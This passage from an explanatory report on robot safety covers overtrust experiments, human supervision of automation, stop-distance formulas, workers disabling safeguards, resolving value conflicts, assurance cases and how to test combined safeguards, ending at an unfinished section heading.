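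A robot's risks also differ from a classifier's. The robot sees a person in many successive frames, so an altered image that fools it once may not cause a collision, but a coat with a pattern that fools it from every angle could. Its laser scanner may still trigger the protective stop even if the camera software fails. Membership inference may be harder for a visitor who sees only whether the robot slows down than for a contractor who can read the detector's confidence scores. Explanations stored for accident investigators could give that contractor more information, and may change how people use the robot.

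The maker should therefore run the same tests on its own detector before and after adding each protection. For the wheelchair repair, the tests would include how often the detector misses people in each group, how often altered images fool it, and how often membership inference succeeds. The last test requires knowing which pictures were in the training set, so the maker should run it before any legal deadline for deleting them. It should then repeat the tests with all the protections applied in the order it will use them, and check whether the robot still slows down for a person in a wheelchair.

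## Anticipating how people respond to a robot's safeguards

A robot can pass every laboratory test and still become dangerous once people get used to it. Patients may follow it without checking where it is going, operators may approve whatever its software recommends, and workers may switch off a sensor that keeps stopping the robot. Many safeguards depend on people not doing these things, but some make people more likely to do them.

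### Following a robot that has just been wrong

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from overreliance, the behavior that results from trusting too much. A questionnaire measures only the state of mind, so it can miss people who say they doubt a robot but follow it anyway.

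*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust, a staged fire at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the design. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the experiment was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

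The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by, marked with exit signs, was in the other direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 took part in smaller variations. In one, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and in another the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the variations also followed it.

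It is less clear that all of these people trusted the robot too much. Smoke filled the hallway they had come through, so it was reasonable to head for another exit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The students may have guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot was visibly wrong, but only a few people faced that situation. The robot's mistakes during the emergency were also the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following it.

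Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, later helped run a virtual version in which people were much less obedient. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that a robot offered to guide participants to an exit on the right, while some of them saw a crowd running to the left. The robot either led them the whole way or pointed them towards another robot further on.

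| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the whole way | Followed a robot that pointed to the next one |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Simulations run at a keyboard lack cues such as the smell of smoke, and Wagner reports mixed results from attempts to confirm them with physical robots. But the left-hand column suggests that people hold a mistake against a robot mainly when they have an alternative. The earlier mistake lowered the robot's percentage by 15 points when there was no crowd and by at least 33 when there was one. A patient alone in a hospital room at night has no crowd to compare the robot with.

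Wagner also recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore fire alarms. Six hours after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, rescuers found some people still at their desks. An authoritative robot would get people to leave sooner, but a side effect could be that they also obey it when it is wrong. Wagner's first principle is that an evacuation robot must do no harm, which implies that a hospital should show that a robot's directions are reliable before giving it flashing lights and a commanding voice.

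### Explanations, friendliness and apologies

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of explainability research, argues that explanations meant to help people judge when a machine is right can have the opposite effect. In one study it cites, people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of weighing its content. In another, on brain scans, detailed and fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations.

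The evidence from robots is weaker. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed each of 176 people one of four videos in which a home healthcare robot tells its user to take her medicine at 4 p.m., although she remembers the time as 5 p.m. In two of the videos, the robot explains the discrepancy using system records, which show that someone changed the schedule from a tablet on the family's shared account. In the other two, it only repeats the time. The researchers also made the robot more sociable in some videos, where it greets the user, recalls earlier conversations, shows empathy and gestures as it speaks.

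Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. The counts for each video give these shares:

| Robot's behaviour | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|
| Explained the discrepancy | 52 of 83 (63%) |
| Did not explain it | 61 of 83 (73%) |
| Sociable | 62 of 84 (74%) |
| Not sociable | 51 of 82 (62%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so the explanation may or may not have made people slightly more careful, but it clearly changed whom they blamed. Without it, half of the participants thought the user had probably made a mistake. The share who suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information rose from 5% without the explanation to 35% with it. Many people who doubted the robot's information still chose the robot's time.

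Wang and colleagues call this a tendency to overtrust. However, the scenario does not establish who was right, and the participants were choosing for a fictional user, so they would not have to take the pill themselves. A better test of overtrust would use a robot that is known to be wrong.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with a robotic dog and 80 students. Each student searched a 30-metre-square outdoor area with the dog for cubes that revealed a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding the right cubes, and either attentive or distant. The attentive dog followed the student and hopped in celebration when she found a useful cube. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

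The students then solved nine visual logic puzzles. Before they answered each one, the dog stood next to the answer it recommended. It recommended the wrong answer for five of the harder puzzles. The researchers had told the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, and many AI products carry a similar warning.

Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as students with a competent dog did. Students with an incompetent and distant dog copied them less often, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Trust ratings showed the same pattern much more strongly. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the incompetent but attentive dog and the competent ones. The results are still a reason to doubt that a warning label protects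 people from a robot they find charming.

Manor and colleagues see attentiveness as an opportunity and suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean and gesture cheerfully towards a worker to keep the worker's trust despite occasional errors. A designer responsible for acceptance might welcome that, but a safety engineer may be counting on the worker to become wary after an error. Anyone who adds friendly behaviour to a robot should therefore list it in the safeguard table, next to the protections that rely on people noticing mistakes.

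Apologies are another way to win back trust after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust rose after a robot succeeded and fell sharply after it failed, and an apology restored only part of the lost trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that apologies, explanations and promises stop working as failures accumulate, and that people lose more trust in a robot when it breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Robots may not need to apologise at all. In the betting study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people saw a robot as reliable again after later successes, without an apology.

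These experiments mostly test whether people regain trust in a robot, and seldom whether they should. An apology doesn't change how reliable the robot is. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people choose between letting a robot deliver medicines on its own, which succeeds 75% of the time, and steering it themselves. In that setting, an apology that persuaded someone to let the robot try again would make deliveries less successful if she could steer it successfully 90% of the time, but more successful if she could do so only 60% of the time.

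A hospital testing an explanation or a friendly voice should therefore measure separately how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the robot gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 950 are right, and anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision instead. An explanation raises the share of right advice that people follow from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 60%. Correct decisions rise from 790 to 875, but people also follow 30 pieces of wrong advice instead of 20. If those concern drug doses, the hospital may prefer to do without the explanation.

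*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check the machine actively, for instance by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. This takes time, and people who see the same question 50 times a day will probably start typing anything. A check that is part of the job may stay effective longer. The medicine robot could require the nurse to scan the patient's wristband before the drawer opens, which would catch a wrong delivery whether or not she trusts the robot.

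### Putting a person in charge of the machine

Many organisations respond to doubts about automation by requiring a person to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works less well than hoped. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. One of those parts is taking over when the machine fails, which takes more skill than routine operation. But operators who rarely run the process by hand gradually lose that skill.

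The other remaining task is watching the robot. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest spending on training. A hospital would find this hard to accept because it probably bought the robot to reduce staffing costs.

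When such a system fails, the supervisor often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the responsibility and protects the technology and its makers. The operator in Uber's Tempe test car is a partial example. She was watching a show, but she also had a task that psychologists would have expected her to do badly.

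Policymakers have kept relying on human supervisors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by having an official click "approve". Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

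Green argues that research supports none of these approaches well, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and by shifting responsibility from the agency that bought it to the official who uses it. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit that evidence to public review under Green's proposal. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, so few lawmakers seem to have followed Green's advice.

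Green's evidence comes mostly from officials reading risk scores. A remote operator watching a robot has even less time to think but can sometimes see directly that something is wrong.

Some of the strongest evidence that oversight helps comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

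This is better evidence than most laboratory studies provide, because trained staff were making real decisions and did not know about the fault. But they had advantages that many supervisors lack. They knew what the caller had said and could look at records, so they did not depend on the score to learn about the family. They actively made each decision instead of waiting for a rare failure, and many had presumably done the job before the software arrived. The study also covers only one agency, and staff did not catch every error.

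*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI. Adding a supervisor who has less information than the machine may therefore make decisions worse.

The medicine robot's remote operator meets these standards poorly, because the privacy filter hides people and most alerts are false alarms. A nurse on the ward can see the floor directly. The hospital could give the nurse the authority to halt or move the robot, leave lifts and blocked routes to the operator, and ensure the operator can ring the ward before using the override.

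The hospital can also measure whether the operator notices people. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to keep screeners in practice and record how many they miss. The hospital could place a training dummy in the corridor without warning the operator. It would need many trials, because an operator who notices 19 dummies out of 20 might still have a true detection rate of only about 75%. The tests could also lead operators to assume that anyone on the floor is a dummy, so operators should treat every case as real until someone on the ward confirms otherwise.

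### How far away a robot must stop

Some factory robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. The necessary distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot comes to rest. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016:

*separation distance = person's approach + robot's travel while reacting + robot's stopping distance + intrusion allowance + position uncertainty*

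The distance the person covers is her walking speed multiplied by the combined reaction and stopping time, because she keeps walking until the robot has stopped. If the system does not measure her speed, the standard value is 1.6 metres per second. The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Position uncertainty covers errors in locating the person and the robot, which the specification lists separately.

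The full specification allows for speeds that change from moment to moment. The products used here are the simpler version for constant speeds. In 2025, ISO incorporated the specification's requirements for this kind of work into a revision of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. A manufacturer should take the exact terms and minimum values from the revised standard.

Suppose a robot uses a camera to find people. It moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 metres and the position uncertainty is 0.1 metres. The workers' representatives do not want managers to use the pictures to monitor workers, so the company adds a privacy filter that blurs each frame before any other software receives it. The filter adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and 0.1 metres to the position uncertainty.

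| Part of the distance | Without the filter (m) | With the filter (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.19 | 1.81 |

The blur adds only 0.10 metres to the required distance, while the delay adds 0.52. If the robot stops whenever someone comes within that distance, the area that triggers a stop grows from 4.4 to 10.3 square metres, a factor of about 2.3.

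The number of stops may not grow by the same factor. If people crossed the floor in random straight lines, the number who entered the circle would grow in proportion to its width, by about 52%, while the total time they spent inside would grow in proportion to its area. But people in a real factory use marked aisles. If an aisle that runs 1.5 metres from the robot was outside the circle before the company added the filter, everyone who walks along it now stops the robot.

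The company could slow the robot to 0.5 m/s. At the same rate of braking, it would need 1.31 metres even with the filter, so the aisle would be clear again, but each task would take longer. A better solution is probably to give the safety software the unfiltered picture, delete it immediately, and filter only the copy that people can watch or store. This would preserve most of the workers' privacy and the robot's original reaction time. The engineers can propose this only if they know what the filter is for, and the representatives need a way to verify that the company deletes the pictures.

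The formula accounts for little human behaviour. It assumes that a person walks towards the robot at a steady speed, but someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the original 0.4 seconds, slightly more than the entire separation distance. It also leaves out how people react to a machine that keeps stopping. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review of robot standards and regulations, found that they focused on preventing collisions and seldom considered workers' behaviour or stress. It attributed this partly to the lack of shared guidelines that would let engineers, psychologists and lawyers work on these safeguards together. The review predates the 2025 revision, but a distance formula would still not predict whether workers leave the sensor switched on.

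### When workers disable the safeguard

Workers often disable machine guards. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The estimate comes from a survey, so it could be too high or too low, and people may hide tampering or overlook it. It is also 20 years old and covers conventional machines such as lathes and presses.

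There seem to be no comparable figures for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Workers might bypass these robots' safeguards less often, because a robot without a fence has no door to prop open. But someone with the password can shrink a stop zone in a minute and leave no visible trace. Some of these robots display a checksum, a short code that changes whenever anyone alters the safety settings, so a factory could easily measure tampering by comparing the code with the approved one each week.

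A larger stop zone could lead to tampering. The robot stops more often, so output falls, supervisors complain, and somebody reduces the zone or covers the sensor. Output then recovers and the complaints stop. If the robot later hits someone, the company may respond with an even larger zone on every robot, which gives workers at the other robots a reason to tamper.

Engineers and social scientists can draw this chain as a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow connects a cause to an effect. A plus sign means the effect rises when the cause rises, and a minus sign means the effect falls. The table lists the arrows for this case and the evidence for each.

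| Cause and effect | Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter delay → size of stop zone | + | Calculated from the formula |
| Size of stop zone → number of stops | + | Estimated; the robot's log can give the real number |
| Number of stops → output | − | Assumed; production records can show it |
| Output → pressure to bypass the sensor | − | Assumed |
| Pressure → disabled sensors | + | Assumed; the German survey measured tampering, but on other machines |
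| Disabled sensors → number of stops | − | Follows from how the robot works |
| Disabled sensors → accidents | + | Very likely, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Accidents → size of stop zone | + | Assumed |

Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it counteracts a change. The loop from stops to output, pressure, disabled sensors and back to stops has three minus signs, so it is balancing. Tampering can therefore last for years, because it solves the problem from the workers' point of view.

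A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change. One such loop, with two minus signs, runs from disabled sensors to more accidents, larger zones, more stops, lower output, more pressure and then more disabled sensors. Because accidents are rare, this loop works slowly, and people at the factory may see only the benefits of tampering for a long time. NASA's managers became used to the shuttle's faulty seals in much the same way.

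Drawing the loops is useful partly because each profession tends to know about different causal links. Engineers can calculate the size of the zone, production managers know what a stop costs, and workers know how people get around the sensor. Workers will probably describe these workarounds only if they don't expect to be punished. Before drawing the loops, the team could use FRAM, which examines how ordinary work varies, to help find out what people actually do.

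The team needs a simulation to find out how strong each effect is and which loop will dominate, because the diagram does not show either. System dynamics is a method for simulating such loops by tracking quantities that accumulate, called stocks, and the flows that fill or drain them. Leveson has used it to study how schedule pressure eroded safety at NASA.

In a very simple model of a factory with 100 robots, the stock is the number of robots with disabled sensors. Each week, workers disable 2% of the working sensors, and inspectors find and restore 10% of the disabled ones. The number of disabled sensors settles at about 17, where the two flows are equal. If the larger stop zone raises the weekly rate of tampering to 5%, the number climbs to 30 within ten weeks and settles at about 33. If inspectors then restore 20% a week, the number falls to 20, which is still more than before the company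 installed the filter.

These rates are invented, and the result depends entirely on them. The most important assumption is the increase from 2% to 5%, which stands in for everything the team does not know about how workers respond to stops. The team can still use the simulation to decide what to measure first. If varying the cost of a stop within a plausible range barely changes the result, but doing the same for tampering changes it a great deal, the factory should spend its money on checking the sensors. It can measure a real rate by installing the filter on a few robots, leaving similar ones as they are, and comparing their checksums and stop logs over several months. Inspectors should restore any disabled sensor as soon as they find it, so that collecting data does not put workers at risk.

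Punishing workers for tampering with safeguards may lead them to hide it without removing their reason for doing it. ISO 14119, the standard for devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard, calls for designers to consider why anyone would want to bypass them. A designer can go through each task, including cleaning, setting up and clearing jams, and check whether it is quicker or easier with the safeguard off. For example, if a worker has to stand next to the robot to adjust its gripper, the robot needs a slow mode that allows this. Otherwise the worker will have to choose between leaving the job undone and switching off the safeguard.

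## Choosing between conflicting safeguards and testing them together

When two safeguards conflict, the team should first try to redesign them to remove the conflict. If that fails, it can limit each safeguard to the situations that need it. If they still conflict, the team has to prioritize one, and if neither choice is acceptable, it should not deploy the system. The order matters because a good redesign may leave everyone as well protected as before, whereas prioritizing one safeguard weakens the other.

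### Redesigning and limiting safeguards

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes two ways to redesign proposed by the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel. Designers first trace each requirement back to the value behind it. For the medicine delivery robot, the requirement is that the filter erases every human figure from the operator's video. This requirement comes from the norm that strangers should not see patients undressed, which in turn comes from the value of privacy.

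In respecification, the designers look for another requirement that serves the same value, such as replacing each person with a grey outline. In innovation, they develop an option that does not exist yet. For example, the maker might build a floor-level sensor that reports a person lying down without taking a picture.

*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* points out that innovation helps only when the available technology causes the conflict between values, not when the values themselves conflict. Some patients want nobody to know that they have fallen, and no sensor can call a nurse while keeping the fall secret. A new device also introduces new assumptions, so the team has to add it to the map and check again. The floor sensor, for example, might mistake a laundry bag for a person.

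If no redesign works, the hospital could run the full filter only in bedrooms and bathrooms and use outlines in the corridors. The ALMI team similarly limited a safeguard when it applied the ban on emergency calls only to users who could respond. The weakness is that the robot has to recognise which situation it is in. If it misidentifies a corridor as a bedroom, the operator loses sight of people again.

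### Four ways to set a priority

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five approaches to such conflicts, from rudimentary to complex, and concludes that none is likely to suit every organisation or system. It recommends looking for conflicts early, setting priorities and weights, and recording the reasons for each decision. A hospital can set the priorities in at least four ways.

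| Method | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | The robot has to act within seconds | A tiny gain for one value costs a great deal of another |
| Weighted scores | The hospital is comparing several designs | People disagree about the weights |
| Deliberation with the people affected | The decision can wait | Powerful participants dominate, or nobody agrees |
| Asking the user at the time | She can answer, and only she bears the consequences | She is unconscious or in a hurry, or others are at risk |

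A fixed ranking such as "injury before privacy" is easy to program and produces the same decision at any hour. Applied strictly, though, it would require the hospital to send unfiltered video from every bathroom, even if this prevented only one bruise in ten years. The hospital can reduce this problem by applying the ranking only after the robot detects a possible fall.

Weighted scores can reflect how well each option meets each goal. Suppose the hospital rates three kinds of video from 0 to 10 for speed of rescue and for privacy, then combines the ratings using three different sets of weights.

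| Video | Rescue | Privacy | Equal weights | 80% on privacy | 80% on rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People erased | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Grey outlines | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Unfiltered | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Each design has the highest total under one set of weights, so whoever chooses the weights can determine which design that is. But the outlines have the highest total whenever rescue has between 33% and 78% of the weight, so people who disagree within that range can still agree on the design. Another danger is that a design can have the highest total despite scoring zero for privacy, as unfiltered video does in the last column. The hospital should therefore set a minimum score for each value before adding up the scores.

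Some AI researchers hope that machines can learn the right weights by observing what people choose. Dobbe and colleagues object that this works poorly when there are few choices to observe or observing them would require surveillance. Both problems apply here, because patients seldom fall and the hospital would have to film them to learn their views on cameras.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes deliberating by reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Participants go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts. They adjust the proposal until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

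Rich and powerful participants could keep rejecting any proposal that does not favour them, so the paper recommends strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could reasonably accept. The hospital also needs a deadline and a temporary rule, such as keeping the robot off the ward at night until the group agrees.

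Asking the user respects her wishes most directly, but a patient on the floor cannot reach the consent prompt. Her answer may also affect other people, for example if the robot is blocking the way to someone else's room. The hospital could ask patients at admission whether an operator may see them after a fall. They would have time to think, although they might feel differently once they have fallen.

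### Assurance cases

Whatever the team decides, it should write down why the result is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Regulators set the goals, and the operator has to show how it meets them.

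The case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Part of the delivery robot's case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The robot is acceptably safe to deliver medicines on this ward at night.
- **Supporting claim:** The operator will not drive the robot into someone lying on the floor.
- **Evidence:** Operators noticed the dummy in staged falls.
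- **Assumption:** Operators see the same video in use as they saw in the tests.

In the last line, two safeguards can defeat each other. If the engineers staged the falls without the privacy filter, their evidence does not support the claim about the finished robot. For each piece of evidence, a reviewer should ask which other safeguards were running at the time.

An assurance case can also become a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan as highlighting this danger. They support safety cases but acknowledge critics' complaint that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking. Organisations mostly adopt them because they seem sensible.

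In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find a related weakness in proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. The usual argument is that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace safety cases also cover the engineering decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. For the hospital, that would mean updating the case whenever someone changes a safeguard.

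An ethics assurance case covers fairness, privacy and autonomy as well as safety. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) builds one for software that shortlists job applicants. It uses STPA to analyse losses, including a loss of fairness. A hospital could reuse its STPA map in the same way. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the 2022 pattern to AI voice agents in healthcare.

That pattern records the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy for each group of people affected. For the delivery robot, the record might include these entries:

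| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients receiving medicines | Quicker delivery | Delay if the robot gets stuck | Few |
| Nurses | Fewer trips to the pharmacy | Blame for the robot's errors | Must unlock the drawer with a badge |
| Visitors | None | Collision | Cannot avoid the robot in a corridor |
| Hospital and maker | Savings and sales | Compensation claims | Few |

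The pattern does not allow people to bear a risk and gain nothing, as the visitors do. It also requires compensation for people who bear a risk for only a minimal benefit, and rules out undue limits on anyone's autonomy. The hospital could remove most of the risk to visitors by running the robot outside visiting hours. If no change to the robot or its surroundings resolves such a problem, the paper's working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable.

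The rule is useful because an average can hide a group that is harmed and gets no benefit. But a hospital could list "a more modern hospital" as a benefit to visitors, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts. The 2022 paper leaves open how to measure many of these benefits and harms, and its example is an imaginary robotaxi service.

Declining to deploy the robot also has drawbacks. Patients may wait longer for their medicines, and nurses keep walking to the pharmacy. The record should therefore compare the robot with what the hospital does now, including how often medicines already arrive late.

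### Testing two safeguards together

An assurance case for combined safeguards needs evidence from testing them together. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes bumps into people, and its maker considers two safeguards. Safeguard A is a chime that warns people the robot is coming, and safeguard B makes the robot swerve around anyone in its way. The maker tests the robot with neither safeguard, with A only, with B only, and with both, and counts how many collisions per 10,000 runs hurt someone.

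| | Without the swerve | With the swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the chime** | 40 | 24 |
| **With the chime** | 20 | 30 |

The chime alone leaves 50% of the harm, and the swerve alone leaves 60%. If the two worked independently in proportion, both together would leave 50% of 60%, or 30%:

*40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12*

The real figure is 30, two and a half times the 12 that a maker would expect after testing the chime and the swerve separately. The pair is still safer than no safeguard but worse than either one alone, perhaps because people hear the chime and step aside just as the robot swerves in the same direction. A maker that had run only the separate tests would have installed both.

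The expected number of injuries depends on what "independent" means. The chime prevents 20 injuries and the swerve prevents 16, so someone who added these would expect 4 injuries to remain. A result of 10 would have been better than multiplication predicts but worse than addition predicts. A result of 30 is bad however the expected figure is calculated, because the maker could prevent more injuries by removing a safeguard.

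If each figure came from a single batch of 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.5 would be about 1.2 to 5.3. The maker could be fairly sure that the safeguards interfere with each other, but not that the pair is worse than the chime alone, because a gap like the one between 20 and 30 often arises by chance. The maker would need about 40,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

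Backup safeguards help less when the same cases defeat them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that developers stack safety techniques because, if each is enough by itself, all of them have to fail before harm occurs. Two independent techniques that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if 30% of the cases that defeat one also defeat the other, they fail together 30 times in 10,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a stack of safeguards for language models let through more attacks and refused more harmless requests than predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

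Combining safeguards can also break one of them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for the stored memory of AI agents, which attackers can fill with false information. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, a component that re-orders search results lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs. They warn that a failure without a crash could have looked like a valid result. Tests should therefore check that each safeguard is working, as well as measure harm.

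The researchers changed only the defences between conditions and gave each run separate storage so that nothing could carry over. Carry-over is harder to prevent with a robot, because people remember the earlier conditions. Nurses who spend a week with the chime may keep stepping aside after the maker turns it off. The maker could test each version on a different but similar ward, or change the order of the versions from ward to ward.

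### Choosing which combinations to test

Twelve safeguards form 66 pairs. Since each can be on or off, they also form 4,096 combinations, counting the one with everything off. Testing every combination 10,000 times would take about 41 million runs.

The team can use the STPA map to decide which pairs of safeguards to test first. Two safeguards are more likely to interfere if they control the same thing, use the same information, depend on the same person or compete for the same time or power. For example, the filter and the operator's override both use the video, and the chime and the swerve both depend on where people step. A lock on the pharmacy door probably has little effect on any of these. If the map narrows the list to 14 pairs, the team can test those thoroughly and check the others more quickly. The team can also use Amulet, the library from Waheed and colleagues, to measure how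 a protection inside the robot's person detector affects other risks.

For the quick check, the team can test seven combinations of the twelve safeguards instead of testing each pair separately. It can choose the combinations so that every pair appears in all four possible states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. These short tests would probably expose a crash like the one in the memory experiment if only two safeguards caused it, but they would not reveal a small rise in injuries.

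As with written rules, the team should check the full set in case three safeguards conflict. It can then remove one safeguard at a time, which takes another 12 tests. If harm falls when the team removes the swerve, the swerve is interfering with something. The team should run these tests in simulation or with dummies, because switching off a protective stop near patients would be reckless.

The map may also miss a connection. To check, the team can randomly pick a few pairs that the map ruled out and test them as thoroughly as the pairs it didn't rule out.

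### How many harm-free runs are enough?

A robot that has completed 1,000 deliveries without hurting anyone may still be too dangerous. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the robot harms someone in no more than 1 run in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of *n* harm-free runs in a row would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The hospital needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

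*0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956*

The hospital would need about 30,000 runs, which is roughly 3 divided by the rate it wants to rule out. If one person is hurt during the runs, the total rises to about 47,000.

A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day would need about two years to complete the 30,000 test deliveries, while ten such robots would need 75 days. A robot whose true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000 deliveries, half the permitted rate, would still probably fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing all 30,000 without harm.

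The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Thousands of deliveries along one quiet corridor are weak evidence about deliveries along a crowded one, and daytime runs do not test the night rules. After a software update that affects safety, the old runs may no longer be valid evidence.

Staged tests can answer part of the question much sooner. Suppose someone falls in the robot's path once in 1,000 runs. To keep injuries from such falls below 1 in 10,000 runs, the robot and its operator must safely handle more than 90% of the falls. If they safely handle 29 out of 29 staged falls with a dummy, the hospital can be 95% confident that they meet this target. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 runs to include that many falls. However, the staged tests cover only this one hazard, and the result depends on the estimate of 1 in 1,000 and on the dummy behaving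 like a patient.

### When different companies own the parts

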